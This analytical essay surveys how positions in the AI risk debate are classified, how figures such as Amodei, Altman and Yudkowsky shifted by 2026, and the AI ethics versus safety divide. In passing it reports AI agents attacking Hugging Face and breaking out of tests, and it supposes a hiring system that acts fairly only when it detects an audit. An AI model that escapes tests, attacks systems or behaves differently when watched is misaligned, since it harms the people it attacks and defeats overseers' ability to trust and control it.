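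Researchers who use this method usually recruit a few dozen people, chosen for their variety. From such a sample they can learn that a viewpoint exists and which beliefs make it up, including combinations that nobody sorting the debate into types had thought of, but not how common the viewpoint is. A view held by ten participants might be held by ten million people in the country or by hardly any.

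## How people, labels and alliances change

Surveys and maps record opinion at a particular time. When McCord published his map in a 2024 essay for the Cosmos Institute, he warned that "the analysis may be obsolete" by the time a reader finished it. A map can go out of date because people change their minds, because a label comes to cover different people, or because events present new choices.

### Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Hendrycks

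Yudkowsky has moved from one end of the debate to the other. In about 1998, he wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible because he thought it would relieve suffering. In a passage that Justen quotes, he wrote that people were "screaming in pain" and that the Singularity would solve such problems. By 2001 he was working on how to design a benevolent AI, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. In 2023, when an open letter asked for a six-month pause, he replied in *Time* that "we need to shut it all down".

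His aims may hardly have changed. He stopped believing that a superintelligence would help people without anyone first working out how to make it do so, and that was enough to move him from one pole of the debate to the other.

Holden Karnofsky's changes are harder to interpret. In 2012 he wrote what Justen calls a "cutting post" about the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation and the forerunner of MIRI. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, was at first very sceptical of AI safety, but in 2016 it made the risks of advanced AI an official funding area. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic. The post and the funding decision are evidence of what he believed, although someone can criticise an institute without dismissing the danger it studies. The job shows only where he works, since people can join Anthropic out of fear of AI as well as hope for it. His classification therefore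 probably needed updating by 2016 if people are sorted by belief, but in 2025 if they are sorted by employer.

Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft California's AI safety bill SB 1047, reportedly raised his p(doom) from 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023. Amadori and colleagues took both figures from a list on Wikipedia, and Hendrycks may not have been estimating the same event each time. If he was, his odds rose from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. A change that large requires evidence 16 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, or four independent pieces of evidence each twice as likely.

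Language models improved a great deal in those two years, so Hendrycks may have had such evidence, but it should have surprised him. Someone who puts the probability at 20% can't consistently expect more than a 25% chance of later putting it at 80%, because 25% of 80% is already 20%. Large as the change was, it would barely show on McCord's map, since Hendrycks would be near the pessimist pole in both years.

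### The Tech Right and "Bluesky AI"

According to Justen, fewer people called themselves e/acc at the end of 2025 than at the movement's peak in 2024, though this is his impression, not a count. He writes that as Silicon Valley moved towards Trump, the Tech Right (his examples are Andreessen and David Sacks) absorbed the movement's enthusiasm for speed and its dislike of regulation.

The Tech Right kept more of e/acc's policy than of its philosophy. The founders of e/acc measured progress by the energy a civilisation uses, which gives no reason to prefer American data centres to Chinese ones, while Justen sums up the Tech Right with the words "America First". Sacks's views on regulation are fairly close to e/acc's, but Verdon would accept machines as humanity's successors and Sacks apparently would not. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026),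 a partisan article that takes Sacks's side, reproduces remarks in which he says his "biggest worry" is that a company will train a superintelligence to see itself as a new species that is free to reject human instructions. In May 2025 he had called loss of control and widespread job loss legitimate concerns, although he thought people were exaggerating them.

The critics of AI's present harms have grown from a specialised community into a broad one. At first they mostly tried to fix AI. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, for example, worked on "model cards", which developers now use widely to describe what a model is for and how well it performs. In 2022 the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that drew on the community's ideas. Justen thinks the community has since merged into a left-leaning coalition that largely opposes AI in its current form. He calls the coalition "Bluesky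 AI", after the social network, and suspects that its members dislike AI products even more than people who expect AI to end the world do.

A coalition's average view can change even if none of its original members change their minds. Suppose a coalition starts with 100 researchers, 20 of whom want to be rid of AI products, and 300 newcomers join, 240 of whom want the same. The share who want this rises from 20% to 65% because of who joined. Anyone who judged the original researchers by the coalition's average view would wrongly conclude that they had become more hostile.

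Some politicians on the left have now also taken up the pessimists' argument. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Casar's reason is that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. This is Yudkowsky's reason rather than Gebru's, and Casar's use of it doesn't show that Gebru or her institute has adopted it.

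Even the word "superintelligence" may change its meaning. In November 2026, Trump wrote that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make "Super Intelligence" the mandatory term for artificial intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*. He didn't explain who would have to use it. If the usage spread, a ban on superintelligence would sound like a ban on all AI, including spam filters, and pollsters couldn't reliably compare answers to the same question from 2024 and 2027.

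### From a dropped pledge to a speed limit

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei told readers to avoid "doomerism". He complained that some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024 and had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who is more pessimistic, replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was posing as the sensible middle while affirming his commitment to the AI race.

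Anthropic seemed to prove Mowshowitz right in February, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

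By September Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down. The phrase "pace the frontier" in his essay's title echoes a letter that AI company employees published in July, which the essay links to. Staff were therefore using the slogan before their chief executives were, and a map that treats each company as a single unit can't show this.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a pause had made "little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. He said that studying the models of 2023 for signs of deception would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had since changed his mind for two reasons. First, AI's ability to help build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which he called a warning to every company. He feared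 that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's account of 2023 omits the purpose of that year's open letter, which, according to Amadori and colleagues, was to buy time for setting up oversight and developing safety protocols. Lawmakers could have used that time no matter how primitive the models were. They also needed an early start if legislators are as slow as Amodei himself suggested in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published by June, where he likened political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

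Dropping the pledge in February and asking for a slowdown in September are easier to reconcile. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if two companies both hurry, 18% if one of them slows down, and 10% if both do. A company that slows down alone gives up its position and lowers the risk by two percentage points, while an agreement that binds both lowers it by ten. So a company could refuse to stop by itself and ask for a law that would stop everyone without contradicting itself.

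In November, however, Anthropic slowed down by itself. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work. Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

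Amodei also proposed a law to slow recursive self-improvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, Anthropic already does not let a new model that advances the frontier do research on its successors for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. The wait matters more as AI gets faster, because if a company's AI could build each model instantly, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year, while a 90-day wait would allow about four.

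Amodei still rejects a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks people can build it safely.

### What the others agreed to

Sam Altman agreed in September that companies should pace frontier AI development, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed all of Dario Amodei's plan. Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.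 Musk's version doesn't meet Amodei's first concern, because a company that withholds a model from its customers can still use it to build the next one.

Altman went further on 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that superintelligence should be limited in how capable it becomes relative to people. They would relax the limits as safety measures improve. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position for me", since he loves technological acceleration, but said he loves people more.

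Google's position is less clear. Sacks complained in August that Demis Hassabis, like Amodei, was behind a plan for a regulator that would test models before release, which suggests that Hassabis favours some restraint. But Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, and pointed out that his company had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

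Trump rejected the idea within days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he saw efforts to limit AI as part of that conspiracy. But at the end of the month he signed an accord with the heads of AI companies, who promised internal controls and outside auditors. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to convene an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027. Trump stressed self-regulation, so he could sign without accepting that anyone should slow down.

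### Evidence, beliefs or interests

Amodei says new evidence changed his mind, and the timing supports his account, because the Hugging Face attack came two months before his essay. But Trump and Zuckerberg could read about the same attack and weren't persuaded, so whether evidence changes people's conclusions also depends on what they already believe and want.

Sacks gave a less flattering explanation in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it wanted rules its smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar charge against the November essay. He argued that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and then shut others out.

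A motive that was there all along can't by itself explain a change. Amodei was already asking the Senate for regulation in July 2023, when he saw no sense in a pause. Anthropic's position in the market may have changed since then. A freeze helps companies near the front at the expense of those further back, which would fit Zuckerberg's reluctance and Mistral's calls for more speed. But commercial interest is hard to separate from fear, because the companies with the most to gain from a freeze, OpenAI and Anthropic, also have the best reason to be frightened. They have had the most direct experience of agents breaking out of tests.

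Sacks's objection is strongest against compulsory testing before release, because a start-up may run out of money while waiting in a queue. It is weaker against the waiting period, because Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier. That holds back the leader and gives everyone else time to catch up.

The stock market listing doesn't support a simple explanation either. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that companies preparing to sell shares want to dominate the market first, which gives them a reason to hurry. Amodei first called for a slowdown while Anthropic was preparing its listing, and he announced the training delay eleven days after the listing. A cynic could say that he waited for the money before doing anything expensive, but he could also have been waiting only for the date when training was due to start.

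Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of its sincerity than essays. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at "real competitive cost", though outsiders have only its word for how large that cost was. Companies can also scale back their promises when they have to carry them out. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the embedded evaluators but reported that the companies were not giving them all the access an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets.

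He also suggested asking whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it, which would separate Amodei's beliefs from his circumstances. If Amodei would, only competition stops him from agreeing with much of the pessimist camp. If he wouldn't, he must think the benefits of continuing outweigh the danger even without a race. Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause include both competition and benefits, so they don't answer the question.

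### Stale placements and failed dimensions

McCord's 2024 essay does not place most of these people. The table below compares their inferred 2024 placements, on a map with a pessimist pole and an accelerationist pole, with their positions in December 2026.

| | Likely place in 2024 | Position in December 2026 | Does the old place still fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Pessimist | Wants development stopped | Yes |
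| Amodei | Pessimist by his risk estimate, accelerationist by his product | Wants a legal speed limit but no pause | As badly as before |
| Altman | Accelerationist, although he signed the extinction warning | Wants limits on superintelligence | No |
| Musk | Either, since he signed the pause letter and founded xAI | Backs pacing but expects research to continue | As badly as before |
| Trump | Accelerationist, through his allies | Rejects a slowdown but signed a voluntary accord | Mostly |
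| Sanders | Absent | Wants superintelligence banned | He needs a place |

Altman's place on the map is out of date, but a mapmaker can correct it by moving his name closer to the pessimists. Ideal types make such movements easier to see, provided the types themselves stay the same. The pessimists' argument has changed little since Bostrom set out its first steps in 2012, so an observer can compare Altman's position with it in 2024 and again in 2026. If the mapmaker had redefined pessimism to mean wanting a permanent ban, Altman would seem not to have moved.

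A dimension of a map fails when it no longer separates people, and moving names around the map can't fix that. Suppose a map sorts ten people by whether they think AI development should slow down. If five say yes and five say no, the question separates 25 of the 45 possible pairs. If nine say yes, it separates only nine pairs, and if all ten do, it separates none.

Whether the question of speed still separates people depends on whom the map covers. It now does little to distinguish Amodei, Altman and Musk, who all accept some kind of slowdown but differ over what to slow. It still separates them from Trump. It also divides AI researchers well if, as the November survey suggests, only a little more than half of them want to slow or stop frontier development.

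McCord's horizontal axis may have a bigger problem. It was meant to separate people who ask which goals are worth having from people who only ask how to reach them. OpenAI now says that AI should preserve individual agency and freedom, and Altman calls how much smarter than people AI should become "a very deep question" for society. Those are McCord's concerns, nearly in his own words. Perhaps Altman now agrees with McCord, or perhaps such language is easy for a company to use. An axis based on what people say about their goals can't distinguish between these possibilities, and it will separate fewer people as more companies adopt this language.

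McCord's financial measure is also out of date. UA.News puts the proceeds of Anthropic's listing at $81.3 billion, more than fifty times his revised ten-year total for existential pessimism. That money will pay for more powerful models, but Anthropic's chief executive wants the law to slow them down, so a new edition of the chart would need a rule for which colour to give the money.

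## What labels do to the debate, and who assigns them

People in the AI debate know what others call them, and many respond. A label can therefore affect whom they trust, whom they work with and what they call themselves. The division between "AI ethics" and "AI safety" is a good example because writers on both sides have described it. AI ethics researchers mostly study present harms, while AI safety researchers mostly study how people could lose control of powerful systems.

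### The pause letter

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed within three days, and the total later passed 30,000. Some of the letter's angriest critics also wanted governments to rein in AI companies.

These critics included Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who once oversaw ethical AI research at Google. The letter cited their paper on the dangers of language models. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell complained that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. In a joint reply that DAIR (2023) published on 31 March, the critics called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary.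 They pointed to existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take responsibility for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including gig workers, artists and the workers who filter chatbots' output.

The reply agrees with the letter more than its tone suggests. It endorses the letter's call for watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, which the same researchers had proposed in 2021. It also agrees that unelected tech leaders shouldn't make decisions about AI. Yet it says the letter addresses none of the harms listed in the reply, even though synthetic media is one of them and watermarks are a response to it. A single law could have contained both a pause and a disclosure rule. The two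 sides disagreed mostly about the reasons for acting and whose worries deserved attention.

### Two caricatures

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that such exchanges created a false picture of two opposed camps. They capitalise the names of these caricatures, "Ethics" and "Alignment". In the caricatures, people in the Ethics camp care about bias and inequality, blame society for them, dismiss recent progress as hype and hold developers responsible. People in the Alignment camp care about extinction, treat it as a technical problem, believe the hype and think competition leaves developers with limited control over the future.

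The usual vocabulary makes the debate worse. Calling bias a "near-term" issue can suggest that people who study it are short-sighted, though bias will persist for the foreseeable future. Reserving "safety" for extinction risk implies that an arrest caused by a faulty face match is not a safety issue. The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, would also drop "near-term" and "long-term", because many experts now expect the supposedly long-term danger within ten years.

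Bristow and colleagues find that Alignment and Ethics researchers both worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, doubt that companies take responsibility seriously, and support many of the same policies. Both groups also fear that today's design mistakes will be hard to undo later. They differ most over how likely AI is to get out of control. Alignment researchers generally think that developers will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while Ethics researchers consider this negligibly likely, or impossible, in the foreseeable future. Their disputes about urgency, money and regulation follow from this disagreement.

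The groups' values differ too. Alignment researchers tend to add up everyone's interests, including those of future people, while Ethics researchers tend to put the worst-off first. Two researchers, one from each group, could therefore agree on how likely every outcome is and still disagree about whether to spare a million comfortable users a small loss or a thousand poor families a ruinous one.

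When Bristow and colleagues describe these differences, they return to two groups with typical beliefs, which is close to the picture they set out to correct. They could answer that groups can differ on average even if many people fit neither, and they do list other identities, such as open-source developers and security professionals. Some of the common ground is also thin, since almost any AI company would say it favours responsible development. Because they withhold some references to protect individuals, readers can't check every accusation they report.

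Their main worry is *ideological sorting*, in which people end up in mutually exclusive groups. Suppose 100 researchers split evenly on whether bias is urgent, and also on whether extinction is. If the two answers are unrelated, half of the people who disagree with a researcher about extinction agree with her about bias. Now suppose 90 of the 100 worry about only one of the dangers, 45 about each. For a researcher among those 90, only a tenth of the people who disagree with her about extinction agree with her about bias. Sorting therefore leaves fewer of what Bristow and colleagues call "surprising validators", people who speak up for the other side's point. Each group then hears less criticism from people it trusts.

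Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, add that open hostility puts off newcomers and crowds out mixed or uncertain positions. They also warn against polite separation, where one group handles fairness, the other handles alignment, and nobody works on problems that involve both. For example, a hiring program might treat applicants fairly only when it detects an audit. A fairness researcher who trusts the audit would miss the deception, and an alignment researcher looking for signs of a takeover might never examine hiring software. Their review of 3,550 papers found that the two fields already share concerns such as transparency and reproducibility.

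Conflict scholars have long regarded sorting as a risk factor for destructive conflict, and Bristow and colleagues cite climate change and Covid-19 as cases where division weakened the response. Labels may have damaged AI policy in the same way, but this is still conjecture because neither paper measures trust or cooperation before and after the labels spread.

### Bender's objection

Bender rejects the idea of a rift that needs healing. Bristow and colleagues cite her July 2023 essay, *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*. A schism divides a group that was once united, and the history they give partly supports her. They trace Ethics to work on algorithmic fairness and to social studies of science, and Alignment to control theory and a community devoted to existential risk, so the two may never have been united.

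She also rejects the spectrum that runs from doomers to "boosters", her word for enthusiasts. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, she calls them two sides of the same coin, because both believe that AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and they disagree only about the outcome. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) denies that the term refers to a coherent set of technologies. Programs that predict protein shapes, play chess and produce text are separate systems, and she thinks grouping them under one name is part of the sales pitch. If she is right, a map that treats ethics and safety as two halves of one field gives safety more credit than it deserves.

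Her image of the coin fits people who expect superintelligence soon, but "inevitable" doesn't fit the pessimists who campaign for a ban. Safety researchers can also state many of their worries without the word "AI". For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were one kind of system, and the break-in is a problem whatever people call the agents. Bender could reply that people built and ran those agents, and that a headline about "AI attacking a company" makes it easy to forget who is accountable.

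### A quarrel over attention

Häggström, who says he sympathizes with the safety side, thinks the two groups are mainly competing for attention and resources. He expected each to tell the other to step back, but found that such calls come overwhelmingly from ethicists, while the safety researchers he talks to almost never object to the ethicists' actual work. This is his own reading of the literature, and he gives no count. Safety researchers also have less reason to ask ethicists to step back if their own concerns already get the headlines.

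Whether talk of extinction takes attention from present harms depends partly on whether total attention is fixed. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 80 on present harms and 20 on extinction. After the letter, they publish 200, with 100 on each. Coverage of present harms has risen by a quarter, but its share has fallen from 80% to 50%. An ethicist who feels pushed aside and a safety researcher who says everyone gained could both be describing the coverage accurately.

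Häggström cites two preliminary studies from 2023. Grunewald found that AI ethics gained attention and resources after that spring, though other events may have caused the increase. In Friedrich's experiment, people who first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling the problems AI ethicists raise. Häggström says neither study is conclusive, but together they count against confident claims that one field deprives the other of attention and resources.

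His explanation of why many ethicists dismiss existential risk is weaker, and he calls it the most speculative part of his essay. He suggests, for example, that speakers who routinely open their talks by dismissing science fiction come to believe that the risk is silly. A critic could just as easily suggest that people who have spent ten years working on extinction become attached to the idea, and neither explanation helps establish how large the risk is.

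### Hacking's looping effect

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking (1936–2023) coined the term *looping effect* for the way people change in response to how others classify them, so that the classification has to change as well. The effect doesn't occur with things like quarks, which behave the same whatever physicists call them. In one of his main examples, multiple personality, patients learned what doctors expected as the diagnosis spread in the late twentieth century, their symptoms changed, and doctors revised their description of the condition.

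Something similar could happen to an AI researcher who studies why chatbots give false answers. A journalist calls her a safety researcher, and safety organisations start inviting her to their events. Some of her old colleagues stop citing her, and she starts reading what her new colleagues read. A few years later she worries about extinction, and journalists conclude that this is what safety researchers worry about. Bristow and colleagues warn that the stereotypes could become a self-fulfilling prophecy in much this way.

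Each step in the loop is plausible, but the evidence covers only parts of it. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* recounts a conversation with a researcher who claimed to "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. The anecdote suggests that researchers avoid a label once it becomes embarrassing, but not that their beliefs or work change with it. To test for the whole loop, someone would have to question the same people before and after they acquired a label, and compare them with similar people who never did.

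### Chosen names and imposed names

People tend to choose flattering names for their own side and unflattering ones for their opponents. "AI safety", "AI ethics", "effective altruism" and "techno-optimism" all make the other side sound worse before anyone has made an argument. Among the unflattering names, "doomer" suggests someone who thinks disaster is certain, yet even Nate Soares denies that extinction is inevitable. Accelerationists use "decel", short for "decelerationist", for anyone who wants to slow AI down. The word describes a policy fairly accurately, but it covers both Amodei, who wants to limit the pace of AI development, and Yudkowsky, who wants to shut it down entirely.

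A name people choose for themselves is reasonable evidence of which camp they want to belong to, while a name imposed by opponents is better evidence of what those opponents dislike. Prospect's account of the OpenAI crisis mixed the two kinds of name when it set "doomers" against "accelerationists", because only the accelerationists use their name with pride. A survey that asked people whether they were doomers would have a similar fault, since someone with a p(doom) of 60% might well say no. Justen avoids the problem by calling every group a "tribe", a word he chose so that it wouldn't sound like a compliment.

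People can also adopt an unwelcome label for themselves. Bender and her co-authors used "stochastic parrot" for a language model that strings likely words together without understanding them. To her surprise, others took it as an insult, though she thinks software can't be insulted. In 2022 Sam Altman applied the phrase to people, tweeting that he was a stochastic parrot and so was the reader. Bender told KQED that he was trying to reclaim a slur and to play down what it means to be human, so that his product would seem as good as a person. That motive is her interpretation.

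### Who draws the maps

The people who map the debate also choose labels, and several have a stake in the result. McCord's map leads the reader to a third way, which is the programme of the institute he founded. Bristow and colleagues reproduce the map among several models that go beyond the false binary, and readers who see it there without McCord's essay are less likely to notice that it leads to his own programme.

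The three doctrines come from staff at Conjecture and at ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. Putting nearly all the doubters into the replacement doctrine suits campaigners who want domination and extinction to look like the main alternatives. Justen works for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Coefficient Giving helps to fund. His first audience included new journalists, who could carry his categories into their reporting.

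People with a stake in the AI debate are more likely to classify its positions misleadingly, but having a stake doesn't show that a particular classification is misleading. Suppose one in ten classifications by people without a stake is misleading, compared with three in ten by people with one. The stake triples the risk, but seven in ten of the classifications by people with a stake are still sound. These people also tend to know the subject well, and a reader who trusted only outsiders would miss much of what insiders know about who funds whom.

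It makes sense to check a classification where its author's interests would distort it most. Justen might have been tempted to go easy on his employer's funder, but he describes its family, board and financial ties to Anthropic in some detail. That counts in his favour, although it doesn't show that he chose the right tribes. Someone who opposes ControlAI's campaign could check the three doctrines by placing the experts from the same definitions and statements and seeing whether the results match. McCord's horizontal axis has already done badly on a similar test, because R. J. Snell would put McCord on the side that McCord reserves for others.

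### Whom the maps leave out

Yudkowsky, Amodei, Andreessen, LeCun and Gebru appear repeatedly on these maps, and all have made their careers largely in the United States. Justen's guide presents China as a rival that everyone in Washington wants to beat, and leaves out disagreements about AI among people in China. Bristow and colleagues mention "the majority world", the regions where most people live, but only as one item in a list that also includes venture capitalists and the open-source community.

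These maps would struggle to place the workers in Mexico who, Bender reports, remotely operate self-driving cars in the United States when the cars need help. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and each needs help 20 times a day, or 20,000 times in total. If the fleet triples and better software halves how often each car needs help, the total rises to 30,000 and the company needs more workers. If the software improves so much that each of the 3,000 cars needs help only four times a day, the total falls to 12,000 and many workers lose their jobs.

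A worker in that office has reason to want the cars to spread quickly and the software to improve slowly. Accelerationists want both to go fast, and pessimists who want to stop the development of more capable AI have different reasons from hers. Critics of present harms come closer to her concerns because they would ask about her pay and job security, but they could easily mistake her for an opponent of the cars. Her views here are a guess based on her economic interests, since Bender describes the work but not what the workers think of it.

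## Describing positions issue by issue

A worker who wants self-driving cars to spread quickly but their software to improve slowly fits none of the schools, but a writer can still record her answer to each question separately. Some alternatives to schools describe positions this way, while others start from a disputed word or a public quarrel. These alternatives keep details that are lost when people are sorted into types, but they take more work to make and to read.

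### Five disagreements, 32 profiles

The 2026 guide by the Cosmos Institute divides the debate into five disagreements:

- Could a language model be conscious? Functionalists think so, provided that it does the right things, such as remembering and representing its own states, while the neuroscientist Anil Seth ties consciousness to the way a living organism keeps itself alive.
- Should governments act before AI does serious harm? Hinton and Bengio want rules ready in advance, while Ball and Cowen want existing institutions to respond to harms as they appear.
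- Does a more capable model come closer to human values? Yudkowsky and Soares think capability and values are independent, while Harry Law thinks a model takes in many human values by learning to predict what people write.
- Can language models produce new explanations? Amodei expects millions of artificial scientists, with only the physical world to slow them down, while the physicist David Deutsch thinks discovery needs guesses that nobody can derive from data.
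- Will AI replace workers? The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and David Autor think good policy can make AI a complement to them, while Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh argue that it could eventually do every task people can and push wages down to the cost of running the machines.

With two answers to each question, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible profiles.

Some people in the guide hold views that don't fit a yes-or-no answer. The philosopher David Chalmers gives AI a 25% chance of being conscious within a decade. This counts as a no, although he takes the possibility far more seriously than Seth does. Hassabis thinks language models are a step towards AGI but that making them bigger won't be enough. Allowing a middle answer to every question would raise the number of profiles to 243.

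People can also give the same answer for different reasons. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks human work will survive even if AI becomes better at everything, because computing power will stay scarce. Suppose an hour of computing can produce $500 of drug research or $40 of bookkeeping. Its owner will choose the research, and someone will still pay a person up to $40 to keep the books. Smith therefore reaches the same answer as Acemoglu without relying on the policies that Acemoglu wants. But if chips become so plentiful that an extra hour of computing costs $2, nobody will pay a person more than $2 for the same bookkeeping, which is Korinek and Suh's worry. Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the company Mechanize to automate all human labour, also expects AI to replace human workers, but welcomes this because he thinks the extra wealth will keep people out of poverty.

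The guide ends by claiming that the answers tend to go together. Functionalists tend to be optimistic about discovery by language models, and people who want precautionary rules often think that capability and values are independent. If both links always held, only eight of the 32 profiles would remain, because the two linked pairs of questions and the question about work would each leave two options. If each link held for 80% of people, independently of the other, 64% would have one of those eight profiles, and the other 36% would be spread over the remaining 24.

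The guide offers no data for these links. Field's survey gives the first link a little support, though it included only seven safety researchers. They were more inclined than other respondents to think both that some AIs may have welfare and that existing methods can lead to AGI. Deutsch is a counterexample. He has long argued that a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does, which is close to functionalism, but he doubts that language models can discover anything. The guide explains the links by temperament, such as whether someone trusts formal arguments more than accumulated practice. That is plausible, but testing it would require measuring temperament with questions that aren't about AI.

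The choice of issues also favours some people's concerns over others'. Bristow and colleagues list nine issues that divide people, including whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic and whether openly released models will pose a significant risk. None of the guide's five questions is directly about who should hold power over AI, so a profile based on them would leave out Gebru's main concern. Using all nine of Bristow's issues instead would mean dealing with 512 profiles.

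### Putting numbers on claims

Rob Bensinger (2023), who then worked at MIRI, complained in *AI Views Snapshots* that online arguments about AI risk kept returning to whether someone belonged to the right tribe. He wanted people to discuss concrete claims and probabilities, so he made a chart of claims for them to fill in and share. Several of the claims are about "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. People say how likely it is to exist by 2035 and by 2100, whether it could disempower humanity within ten years, and whether it would do so. They also judge whether governments will be reasonable and whether never building such AI would be a tragedy.

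The chart separates beliefs that the label "doomer" combines. A person can think that AI will be able to overpower humanity but almost certainly won't do so. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, filled in the chart this way.

Tang also thought that STEM+ AI would exist by 2035 but not by 2100. One reader took this for a contradiction, but Tang explained that human scientists would improve, with the help of technology that connects them, until AI no longer beat the best of them. Numbers like these are hard to interpret when the claim is ambiguous, as some of the claims were. One was that if AI wiped out humanity and settled the universe itself, the future would be about as good as if humanity had survived, or better. Suppose two people agree that a future run by AI has a 10% chance of being great and is otherwise mediocre, while a human future has a 50% chance of being great. One might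 answer 55%, the probability that the AI future turns out at least as well (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). The other might answer close to zero, because they take the claim to be about averages and the AI future is clearly worse on average.

The table below applies the same idea to the three *AI 2027* authors who signed the joint article in Asterisk, and to Narayanan and Kapoor. Neither group has published an answer to each of Bensinger's claims, so the table uses different ones. The *AI 2027* authors' entry on self-improvement comes from the AI Futures Project, which in 2025 expected the process to begin within two to ten years.

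| Claim | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| AI will match the best people at virtually everything by 2035 | 50% or more, from their median dates | Very unlikely, since they expect people to outdo AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| AI will begin improving itself in a runaway loop by 2035 | Likely | Doubtful in 2025, but now a condition on their forecast |
| People can control superhuman AI without solving alignment | No | Yes |
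| Alignment is unsolved today | Yes | Yes |
| AI is at least as important as the internet | Yes | Yes |
| Governments should watch for secret attempts at rapid self-improvement | Yes | Yes |

The two groups agree on half of the claims, but the rows aren't equally important. The AI Futures Project thinks a self-improvement loop would produce systems so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter. Someone who changed their answer to the second row would therefore also change their answer to the first and probably the third. A profile lists a person's beliefs without showing which of them depend on others.

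People can also give the same probability for different reasons. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander assigns some probability to dates after 2045, partly because he may be fundamentally wrong and partly because intelligent people such as the "normal technology" team disagree with him. Someone else might give the same probability because of a detailed argument about chip supplies. New evidence about chips should change the second person's estimate much more than Alexander's.

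### Eight weeks of argument

If some beliefs depend on others, two opponents could save time by looking for a question whose answer would change their minds. Forecasters call this a *crux*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a search for cruxes in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree do research together instead of criticising each other's work afterwards.

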